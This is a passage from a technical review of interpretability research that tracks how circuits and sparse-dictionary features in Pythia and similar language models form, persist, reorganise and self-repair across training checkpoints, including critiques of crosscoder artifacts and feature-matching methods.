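He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten runs of Pythia-160M on IOI, agreement, pronouns and induction. They used 56 checkpoints and 1,000 pairs of prompts for each task. In each pair, they copied the outputs of some attention heads at the last token of the first prompt into the second. If the model then preferred the answer to the first prompt, those heads had carried the answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that carried the answer on more than 90% of pairs.

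All ten finished models were 91% to 99% accurate on IOI. Two needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining model, the smallest set that the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run but only 23.6% in another.

The mechanism also varied within a run. In the original Pythia-160M, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads found grew from one to five, changing size 12 times. Tigges and colleagues found a stable algorithm in this same model. The two results are compatible because several heads can share a function that one head used to perform, while the function itself stays the same.

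Across all runs and tasks, He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. In 106 of 161 cases, the size of the smallest set changed at one or more of three success thresholds. This figure probably exaggerates the reorganisation. If a head's success rate slips from 90.1% to 89.9%, the smallest set can grow from one head to two, although almost nothing has changed. The fall from 93% to 29% is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

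Small test sets can also make a circuit appear to change when it hasn't. A study by He and colleagues checked whether the sets of heads proposed by their search would still be enough with one head fewer. None would, but estimates from 100 prompts wrongly indicated that they would 12% of the time, and 38% of the time when the true success rate was within two points of the threshold. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences for IOI, so some of the fluctuation in which components belong to their circuits may be noise.

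The agreement circuit of Pythia-1B became more concentrated during training, while the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M spread out. The direction of change also differed within the agreement task. In eight of the ten 410M seeds that Yao and colleagues studied, the leading head for agreement had a lower score at the end of training than the leading head at step 2,000. So detection of grammatical number became concentrated in fewer neurons, while carrying that information depended less on one head in most seeds.

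### Self-repair as an explanation for steady behaviour

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady while heads change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope without them.

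The best-known example is the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, which has three main name-mover heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in Pythia and other models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found that models partly compensate for the removal of many heads in later layers, though the amount varies greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions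 are larger after the division.

Another part of the self-repair comes from components that normally counteract the head. Suppose one component adds 1 to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two heads that normally lower the predicted name's score account for 39% of the self-repair after GPT-2 small's name-mover heads are removed.

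Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair more generally. Instead of only deleting a signal, they varied its strength *λ* from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost would do nothing at first and then jump. What they saw was close to a straight line:

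contribution of the later component = *a* + *γλ*

Here *a* and *γ* are constants, and a negative *γ* means the component opposes the signal. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 components tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. On this account, the compensating components do the same thing before and after the ablation, rather than detecting damage and responding to it.

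All these experiments change activations in a model whose weights are fixed, whereas heads lose their roles through thousands of weight updates. Self-repair could still matter during training. If the response is linear, an opposing component would partly compensate for a head's slow decline, just as it does for a sudden deletion. And if losing a head barely raises the loss, training would put little pressure on the model to keep it, so self-repair would make turnover more likely as well as harder to detect.

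Self-repair cannot be the whole explanation. Tigges and colleagues identified name-mover heads by passing a name through the head's weights and checking whether it came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. L4 H6 stopped passing this test, so its weights or the representation of the names must have changed, and the same is true of any head that began to pass it. Ordinary training can produce such replacements without a special repair mechanism, because when one head weakens and the loss rises, gradient descent strengthens whatever else reduces the loss. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, so the explanation may not apply to them at all.

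There is little evidence on how self-repair changes with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on IOI sentences and found that self-repair of one head, L9 H9, increased roughly linearly before shifting abruptly. The paper suggests dropout and a growing number of backup name-mover heads as possible causes. A more direct test would be to remove L4 H6 from Pythia-160M shortly before it loses its role and see whether the heads that later replace it already compensate.

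Backups also complicate the evidence for turnover. Gong and colleagues tested how well different methods picked out the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP-IG, the method Tigges and colleagues used to find circuits, scored 0.58. Gong and colleagues' own method, which measures how much more each head matters once the main heads are removed, scored 0.94. A head that seems to join a circuit late in training may therefore have been able to do the job much earlier.

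### Which parts last, and what accuracy can show

In these small models, the coarse algorithm is the most durable part of a circuit. The neurons that detect number come next, at least from about step 8,000 and in runs without loss spikes. The heads that carry information to the last token are the least durable. A detector for plural nouns may persist because it is useful for many predictions besides the verb. A head that carries the number may be easier to replace, because any later head that can attend to the subject could learn to do the same. Yao and colleagues propose that the early circuit forms partly by chance from whatever features happen to help, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

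How stable a circuit looks depends on which checkpoint the analysis starts from. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected a suppression head in each finished model and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, the head gave 0.9% of its attention to the second mention of a word at step 2,000, 85% by step 3,000, and 93% at the end of training. This shows when the head acquired its role, but the method would miss a head like L4 H6, which had a role early on and lost it. Measuring how much early structure disappears requires starting from an early checkpoint and working forwards.

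Steady accuracy is poor evidence that any of this structure has stayed the same, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score. In the finished Pythia-1B, the average agreement gap of 3.48 corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the correct verb. Halving the gap would still leave odds of almost 6 to 1, so a circuit could weaken considerably before many answers changed. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, Pythia-1B's accuracy even fell by four percentage points while its average gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48.

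The training objective doesn't favour one mechanism over another if both produce the same predictions. Ablating the same component at both checkpoints is therefore a better test of whether a mechanism has persisted than comparing accuracy. Backups can distort this test too, because a component can become less necessary simply because others now perform the same function.

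## One feature dictionary shared by many checkpoints: what crosscoders show

A circuit analysis starts from a task the researcher picked, so it misses early structure that serves other purposes. A feature dictionary is instead built from a layer's activations and is meant to list everything the layer represents. With a crosscoder, researchers can fit one dictionary to many checkpoints and see when each feature forms, how strong it is later and whether it disappears. Crosscoder evidence mainly concerns the features' firing patterns and directions, though some studies also test their causal role.

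### From sparse autoencoder to crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder handles one layer of one model. Let *x* be the layer's activation at a token, such as the 768 numbers in the residual stream of Pythia-160M. An encoder gives each feature *i* an activation

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

where *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds *x* by adding up the features' decoder vectors *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, training minimises

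‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, scaled by *λ*, which keeps most features at zero on most tokens. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, known as the decoder norm, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors long.

Autoencoders fitted separately to two checkpoints produce two separate lists, which also depend on the random seed. *Features have life history. And we should care* matches such lists afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that produces a single list from the start. In its checkpoint version, every checkpoint *t* has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature has only one activation per token:

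*fᵢ* = ReLU(Σₜ *wᵢᵗ* · *xᵗ* + *bᵢ*)

The crosscoder reads the same text through all the checkpoints, adds up their evidence, and decides once how strongly "plural noun" is active. Each checkpoint's decoder then uses that number to rebuild its own activations. The loss is

Σₜ ‖*xᵗ* − *x̂ᵗ*‖² + *λ* Σₜ Σᵢ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢᵗ*‖

A crosscoder counts a feature as the same at two checkpoints if it fires on the same tokens, even if its direction differs. The angle between the feature's two decoder vectors shows whether the direction has changed, and their norms show how strong the feature is at each checkpoint.

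A decoder norm near zero usually means that the feature is absent from that checkpoint, because the loss penalizes decoder vectors that don't improve the reconstruction. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on certain tokens, and one checkpoint's activations on those tokens contain a component of length *s* along the feature's direction. A decoder vector of length *r* in that direction then contributes (*s* − *r*)² + *λr* to the loss. This is smallest when *r* is *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if *s* is below *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.5, a component of length 1 gets a decoder vector of length 0.75, and a missing component gets a vector of length zero. A component of length 0.2 also gets a vector of length zero, so a norm near zero can also mean that the feature is present but weak.

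The loss penalizes the sum of a feature's decoder norms across checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues considered concatenating the feature's decoder vectors and penalizing the norm of the result instead. For a feature with a norm of 1 at one checkpoint, a norm of 0.1 at another would then add only 0.005 to the penalty, compared with 0.1 under the sum. The sum therefore pushes small norms towards zero much harder, which separates features present at only some checkpoints from those present at all of them.

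### Two kinds of feature history in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, using the middle layers of the 160-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The dictionaries had up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. Most features followed one of two patterns across the checkpoints.

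Initialisation features are present before any training. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then gradually decay. An untrained network can have features because its random weights already give different tokens different vectors, so a dictionary can find detectors for single tokens. In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most features were of this kind, while most middle layers resembled the layer in the main analysis.

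Emergent features start to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually. A few appear only late in training. To see whether features that form later are more complex, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme running through varied contexts). The ratings correlated weakly with the step at which a feature was strongest (r = 0.31), so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rated complexity.

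The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues think the model is mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They found that its predictions in this period came close to matching the actual frequencies of tokens and token pairs, and that the loss approached the level a model using only these frequencies could reach.

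They checked their use of decoder norms without relying on the decoder. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature was active. The classifier's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so where the norm is large, the checkpoint's activations usually carry information about whether the feature is active.

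### What a lifetime above 60% means

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the share of the 32 checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. They need a threshold because their crosscoder gives absent features a small norm rather than zero. Most emergent features had lifetimes above 60%.

The checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Twenty come before step 10,000, in the first 7% of training, and only 12 cover the rest. This result therefore doesn't show that a typical feature lasts for a little over half of pretraining.

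| History of the feature | Checkpoints present | Lifetime | Share of training steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms at step 1,000, lasts to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| Forms at step 2,000, lasts to the end | 20 | 63% | 99% |
| Forms at step 3,000, lasts to the end | 19 | 59% | 98% |
| Forms at step 14,000, lasts to the end | 12 | 38% | 90% |
| Forms at step 1,000, gone after step 9,000 | 9 | 28% | 6% |
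| Present at initialisation, gone after step 9,000 | 20 | 63% | 6% |

A feature must be present in at least 20 checkpoints to have a lifetime above 60%. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21, so it can be missing from only one of those and still exceed 60%. A feature that forms at step 3,000 cannot reach 60%. Taken literally, the result means that most emergent features in this dictionary had formed by about step 2,000 and then lasted almost to the end of training, which is much stronger evidence of persistence than the 60% figure suggests.

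Short lifetimes are harder to interpret, because a feature can have one either by forming late or by disappearing early. A feature that forms after step 10,000 scores at most 38%, even if it lasts until training ends. The threshold for counting a feature as present is also lenient. If the norms are scaled so that each feature's peak is 1, as in the study's plots, a feature can lose more than two-thirds of its peak strength and still meet the threshold.

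The crosscoder also favours features that last. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why in the case of two models. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error twice, so if it has a net benefit, that benefit is twice that of a similar feature in only one model. A dictionary of limited size will therefore include shared features first. By the same reasoning, a feature that is equally useful at 21 of Ge and colleagues' checkpoints brings 21 times the benefit of one that appears at a single checkpoint, so the crosscoder may have missed many short-lived features. The long lifetimes are good evidence about the features it found, but they probably overstate how much of the layer's early content survived.

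### The turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues also compared each emergent feature's decoder vectors across checkpoints. Directions from before and after about step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. After that the features kept rotating, but slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so even a moderate similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

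The break at step 1,000 is weaker evidence about persistence than the slow rotation afterwards. Most emergent features hardly exist before the break, and the direction of a decoder vector with almost no length may mean very little, so the near-orthogonality partly reflects when the features formed. During the slow rotation, the features are strong throughout, which suggests that they partly keep their directions for the remaining 99% of training.

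Other evidence for a turning point comes from the weights. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token and converts the last layer's output into a score for each token. They fitted a crosscoder to these rows at 32 checkpoints, so each feature stands for a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. Fitting the crosscoder requires no text because the rows are weights.

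They combined six measures of change, including how far the decoder vectors rotated and how much their norms changed. In the 160-million, 1-billion and 6.9-billion Pythia models, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The largest change fell in this window for 20 of 21 dictionaries with different settings, and in the adjacent window for the other. During roughly the same period, the rows of Pythia-160M's matrix came to separate categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. By step 1,000, they could read all 35 categories they tested from the rows.

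Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430, which falls inside this window, so the turning point could be an effect of the schedule. He et al. tested this on models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up period left the typical feature's peak at the same checkpoint. Raising the learning rate of the unembedding matrix alone to four times its usual value moved the peak from step 64 to step 32, and lowering it to a quarter moved the peak to step 128. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Each setting was run only once, but the results suggest that the timing of early development depends partly on how fast a component learns and does little to predict the final loss.

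When the unembedding features formed and whether they lasted varied between models. In the two smaller Pythia models, some decayed early, some persisted and others formed late. Nearly all of them persisted in Pythia-6.9B, while most formed late in OLMo-2-7B. These shares depend heavily on which checkpoints the dictionary covers. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features decayed early, but only 0.02% did when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. Ge and colleagues included 11 checkpoints from before step 1,000, so their initialisation features may likewise be in the dictionary because of the large number of nearly untrained checkpoints.

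One test in the study bears directly on whether a direction persists. He and colleagues took the last layer's output in Pythia-1B at step 1,000, on agreement prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", and replaced the model's unembedding matrix with the one from the end of training. Accuracy rose from 80% to 92.5%. When they first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So at step 1,000 the model already represented grammatical number along a direction that the final matrix could read without realignment. The test covers only one grammatical distinction, but it uses the last layer, which should be the least stable if layers converge from the bottom up.

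### Why induction features appear so late

Using simple rules, Ge and colleagues picked out 230 previous-token features and 827 induction features in Pythia-6.9B. The previous-token features formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and the induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They note that this order fits the way induction heads depend on previous-token heads. The dates are harder to reconcile, because the induction features seem to form at least ten times later than the induction heads. By the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads in Pythia start to form at about step 390, and other studies found strong ones by step 1,000.

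Part of the reason induction features appear later than induction heads is that a single head can copy any token, while a dictionary feature usually stands for something more specific. To count as an induction feature, a feature had to fire just before the repeated part of a token pair and not fire at the pair's first occurrence, in at least 20 instances among its 20 most strongly activating texts. A feature that fires where a variable name is about to recur in computer code could pass this test. The model may need thousands of steps after the copying head forms to learn such specialised features.

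The dictionary can also make an old feature look new. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found a feature that fires on long passages of repeated text and contributes to the induction task. After step 2,000, nearly every checkpoint had exactly one such feature, but the smallest dictionary split it into three entries and the largest into eight, each active for a different stretch of training. The entries had similar directions but slightly different firing patterns. If this also happened in Pythia-6.9B, some of its late induction features could be refined versions of earlier ones.

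A third possibility is that the late dates reflect the choice of layer. The crosscoder covered only layer 16 of 32, so it could not capture what induction heads in higher layers wrote to the residual stream. The late dates are therefore weak evidence against induction heads forming early, which researchers have observed directly in the attention patterns. Researchers could settle the question by ablating the heads at step 2,000 and checking which features change.

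### Which features the model uses

A large decoder norm does not show that the model depends on a feature. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut measured causal importance directly, using models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and multilingual BLOOM families. They chose checkpoints where the middle layer's activations or accuracy on subject-verb agreement changed noticeably, and fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to two or three checkpoints at a time.

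A feature's indirect effect (IE) is how far the agreement gap falls when the feature is set to zero. It is positive if the feature helps the model choose the right verb. Computing it exactly for every feature would be slow, so they estimated it with integrated gradients, as in the circuit studies. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint *t* is then

RelIE*ᵗ* = |IE*ᵗ*| / (|IE¹| + |IE²| + |IE³|)

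If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35, its scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The following features are from Pythia-1B checkpoints at steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

| What the feature fires on | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
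| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on detectors for particular tokens and irregular nouns. Later, it relied on detectors for grammatical classes instead. Prepositions also became important late in training, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that, by the end of training, the head that carries the subject's number in the same model gets part of that information from the preposition.

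Agreement accuracy in Pythia-1B had levelled off by step 2,000. The step-2,000 and final checkpoints shared most of the important features, but many others mattered at only one of these checkpoints. The model therefore kept replacing some of the features it used for a task it could already do. OLMo-1B showed the same trend over a much longer run. It was still forming new grammatical detectors between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, when accuracy had mostly levelled off.

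BLOOM also came to use the same features for more languages during pretraining. At 6 billion tokens, it had a separate detector for English main verbs, and most of the features shared between languages were for punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, the ten most important features for number agreement overlapped much more between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese than they had at 55 billion tokens, although accuracy was similar at both points. The model kept more separate features for Hindi and Arabic, which have more complex agreement.

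The relative indirect effect has two weaknesses as a measure of persistence. It is a share, so a feature's score for an early checkpoint falls if the feature becomes more important later, even though its early effect was the same. It also uses absolute values, so a feature that helped with agreement at step 2,000 and hurt it equally at the end would look perfectly shared.

Ge and colleagues used a similar method to study which features causally matter in Pythia-160M on prompts such as "The teachers near the desk". The main features included those for plural nouns, which formed first, and those that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or detect where they end. Three features of the second kind were each the most important at different points in training. Removing a few dozen top features was enough to disrupt the task at every checkpoint. As in the neuron-level studies of agreement, the basic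 detectors seem to form early, while the parts that use them keep changing.

### Features that only seem to appear or vanish

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard crosscoder can report differences that don't exist. The paper compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after chat training. Most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder attributed to chat training were also in the original model, although their decoder norm there was near zero, which should mean that a feature is absent.

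They identified two causes, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. In complete shrinkage, a feature is present but faint, like the component of length 0.2 in the earlier example, and the sparsity penalty drives its decoder norm to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder lists one feature twice. Suppose that "plural noun" is equally strong at two checkpoints. One shared entry is penalized for two decoder vectors each time it fires, while two separate entries, one for each checkpoint, are penalized for one vector each. The total penalty is the same, so the loss is equal for both solutions, but the second looks like an old feature disappearing and a new one forming.

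Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling to detect both problems. They take a feature that supposedly exists only in the chat model and find the multiple *β* of its contribution that best fits the original model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first *β* by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The test reveals shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error, where the missing component ends up, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

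Minder and colleagues instead enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of data. Small decoder vectors are then not penalized, and a duplicated feature uses up two places instead of one. With BatchTopK, ranking features by norm identified the useful ones, which it did not do in the standard crosscoder. To test this, they added chat-specific features to the original model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half of the features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions on the first few tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half.

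This matters for the pretraining results because *Crosscoding Through Time* uses the standard loss. If a feature's decoder vector is wrongly shrunk to zero, its estimated effect on the verb is also zero, so the relative indirect effect would be wrong too. Some of the turnover after accuracy levelled off could therefore be an artefact, and latent scaling would be a good way to check. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, which should reduce shrinkage, but it is still steepest for weak ones and could remove a weak feature.

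Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK still have the opposite bias, towards shared features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used BatchTopK to compare Llama and Qwen, two models from different developers. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had, on average, 11% of their total decoder norm in Qwen. To reduce this bias, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that those features could not help reconstruct the other model's activations. On artificial data where the model-specific concepts were known, this recovered more of them but usually also produced more false positives. Researchers could similarly reserve part of a dictionary for early checkpoints to look for short-lived features that current dictionaries leave out.

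### Firing patterns that change during training

The shared activation keeps a feature's identity fixed across checkpoints, but it also prevents the crosscoder from showing a change in what a feature responds to. Suppose a direction marks all plural nouns at step 2,000 but only plural subjects at the end of training. The crosscoder cannot give one feature two firing patterns, so it may learn two features, one of which seems to fade as the other forms. Or it may learn only a "plural subject" feature and give it a decoder vector at step 2,000 as well, because plural subjects are also plural nouns. The direction would then seem to have marked only plural subjects all along.

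Ge and colleagues' version is slightly more flexible. It counts a feature as active at a checkpoint only if the feature's activation multiplied by its decoder norm at that checkpoint passes a threshold, so a feature fires on fewer tokens where its decoder norm is smaller. But the ranking of tokens by activation strength is still the same at every checkpoint. Their split repeated-text feature shows how the first kind of error can arise in practice, though they describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that fire often. Minder and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a different firing pattern, and they leave the problem open.

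Crosscoders fitted to different layers of one model provide evidence that the second kind of error is possible. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) fitted crosscoders to eight layers at a time and found that the decoder norms were spread almost evenly across them. They then removed one layer's activations from the input at a time and measured how much each feature's activation changed. On average, a feature depended on only about two layers. A decoder vector at a given layer shows that the feature's activation helps to predict that layer's activations, but the crosscoder may be detecting the feature at another layer. Demou and colleagues did not test checkpoints, but the same experiment would work for them. If removing the step-2,000 activations left a feature's activation unchanged, its decoder norm at step 2,000 would be poor evidence that the model had the feature by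 then. Ge and colleagues' classifiers offer some protection against this error because they read each checkpoint separately.

### Cost and coverage

Crosscoders take a lot of compute because every checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 features and covers 32 checkpoints with 768 dimensions each, so it has about 4.8 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that comparing three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model took roughly 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. It predicts difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters, but suggests processing the checkpoints one at a time.

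Crosscoders take a lot of computation to train, but their dictionaries seem no worse than those of separate autoencoders. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder explained about as much of the variance at each checkpoint as a separate autoencoder did, with a similar number of active features. Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million features to two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, so model size is not in itself an obstacle. But following a large model through pretraining would require many checkpoints and a crosscoder big enough to cover them.

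So far, the main results on activations come from the middle layers of models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Ge and colleagues covered every layer only in Pythia-160M, and they used a smaller dictionary there.

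## Separate dictionaries matched across checkpoints: which features survive

A crosscoder cannot show a feature's firing pattern changing, so some researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and then match the features across checkpoints. Each autoencoder's dictionary describes only its own checkpoint, but the matches can be wrong, and two dictionaries can differ even if the model has not changed. These studies mainly examine whether firing patterns and directions persist, and one also tests whether the model causally uses the features.

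### Whole dictionaries and warm starts

The simplest approach does not match individual features across checkpoints. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features at each of six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They sorted the features by the language of the texts that activated them most. Early in training, most features fired on both languages and had no clear meaning. By the middle checkpoints, more features were specific to one language, such as one at step 10,000 that fired on the English word "known". Towards the end, features that fired on both languages became common again, but many now had a meaning shared across the languages, such as one that fired wherever a text defined a term.

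This fits the growth of shared features in the multilingual BLOOM model, but it describes populations of features rather than individual ones. The detector for "known" may have broadened, or the model may have kept it and added others. The falling share of single-language features shows that some of them left the dictionary, but not which ones.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) train the first autoencoder from scratch and start each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous autoencoder's weights. In Pythia-410M, the first fit took 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 to 15 million. With this warm start, every feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers can see what the same entry fires on at each checkpoint. One entry fired on "firm" in all its senses in the untrained model, but by the end of training its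 strongest examples all used the word to mean a company.

Some dictionary entries kept firing on the same token throughout training, others switched to a new token or concept, and others went from noise to a clear meaning. Their directions often kept changing after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training. Crosscoders also showed directions rotating slowly after step 1,000, so both methods suggest that a feature's firing pattern can persist while its direction drifts.

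A warm start can make features look more stable than they are. Training changes an old entry only if the change lowers the loss, so the dictionary may keep an entry that training from scratch would not have produced. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and got similar curves for how features formed and how their directions aligned. This is evidence against the possibility that early features used up the dictionary's capacity before later ones could form. But the backward run also uses warm starts, so it cannot show how much of the continuity comes from the warm starts themselves. Xu and colleagues also think it is infeasible to follow every initial feature to the end, partly because two autoencoders can diverge even when trained on the same activations.

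### Matching features by what they fire on

*Features have life history. And we should care* trained a separate autoencoder, without warm starts, for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). The researchers ran each model on the same 20,000 token positions and correlated the activations of every feature at one checkpoint with those of every feature at the next. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and counted a pair as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5. A feature counted as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the positions.

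Features that fired broadly at step 1,000 were far more likely to have an unbroken chain of matches to the end of training. The researchers measured breadth by the entropy of the firing pattern, which is high when a feature's activity is spread over many tokens. They also classed features as long-lived if they were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
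|---|---|---|
| Survival to the end, broadest quarter at step 1,000 | 43% | 38% |
| Survival to the end, narrowest quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Long-lived features | 51 | 49 |
| Their share of the features active at the end | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Long-lived features present by step 1,000 | 37 (73%) | 29 (59%) |

The last row is weaker evidence of early formation than it looks, because the definition excludes features that appear late. A feature stable in four of six checkpoints must have appeared by step 40,000. The study reports that stricter thresholds strengthen the result, but they only remove later features from the count. In Pythia-160M, the number of features present by step 1,000 is 37 under every threshold, while their share rises to 86% for features stable in five checkpoints and 100% for features stable in all six. The 100% is guaranteed, because a feature present at all six checkpoints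 must be present at step 1,000.

The survival rates also seem inconsistent with the size of the long-lived set. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, so the broadest quarter has about 800 members. A 43% survival rate would leave about 340 of these, far more than the 37 features in the long-lived set that were present throughout. An appendix mentions further criteria for the set, including that a feature's firing pattern must contain those of many others, which may explain the difference. If so, the set includes only some of the surviving features, and persistence is more common than 2% suggests.

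About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active in the untrained network, like the initialisation features that crosscoders find. Some of this early structure therefore comes from random weights that training amplified.

At step 1,000, the firing patterns of the long-lived features already correlated highly with their final ones, but their decoder directions barely resembled the final directions. Replacing these features' directions in the final dictionaries with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features altogether did in either model.

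However, the researchers chose these features because their firing patterns matched from checkpoint to checkpoint, while their directions were free to change. Some of the contrast between stable firing and unstable direction therefore comes from the selection. The comparison also started at step 1,000, where crosscoders also showed a sharp break in direction, so starting at step 2,000 might have shown more agreement.

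### What depends on the long-lived features

To test whether the model uses the long-lived features, the researchers ablated all of them together, across all four layers, and measured the increase in loss beyond that caused by the dictionaries' reconstructions. They did the same for two comparison groups of about the same size. Features in the first group had shorter histories but a similar place in a containment hierarchy, where one feature contains another if it fires on the tokens where the other fires. Features in the second group contained no others and were matched for layer and firing rate.

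| Features removed | Pythia-160M, rise in loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, rise in loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Shorter-lived, similar place in the hierarchy | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Containing no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, the long-lived features clearly matter more than either comparison group. In Pythia-160M, the first two intervals overlap from 0.51 to 0.90, so it is uncertain whether removing long-lived features does more harm. There could still be a real difference, and an interval for the difference itself, computed passage by passage, would test this better. The results for the comparison groups also differ between the two models. Removing the features that contain no others did no harm in the smaller model, but in the larger one it did more harm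 than removing the shorter-lived group.

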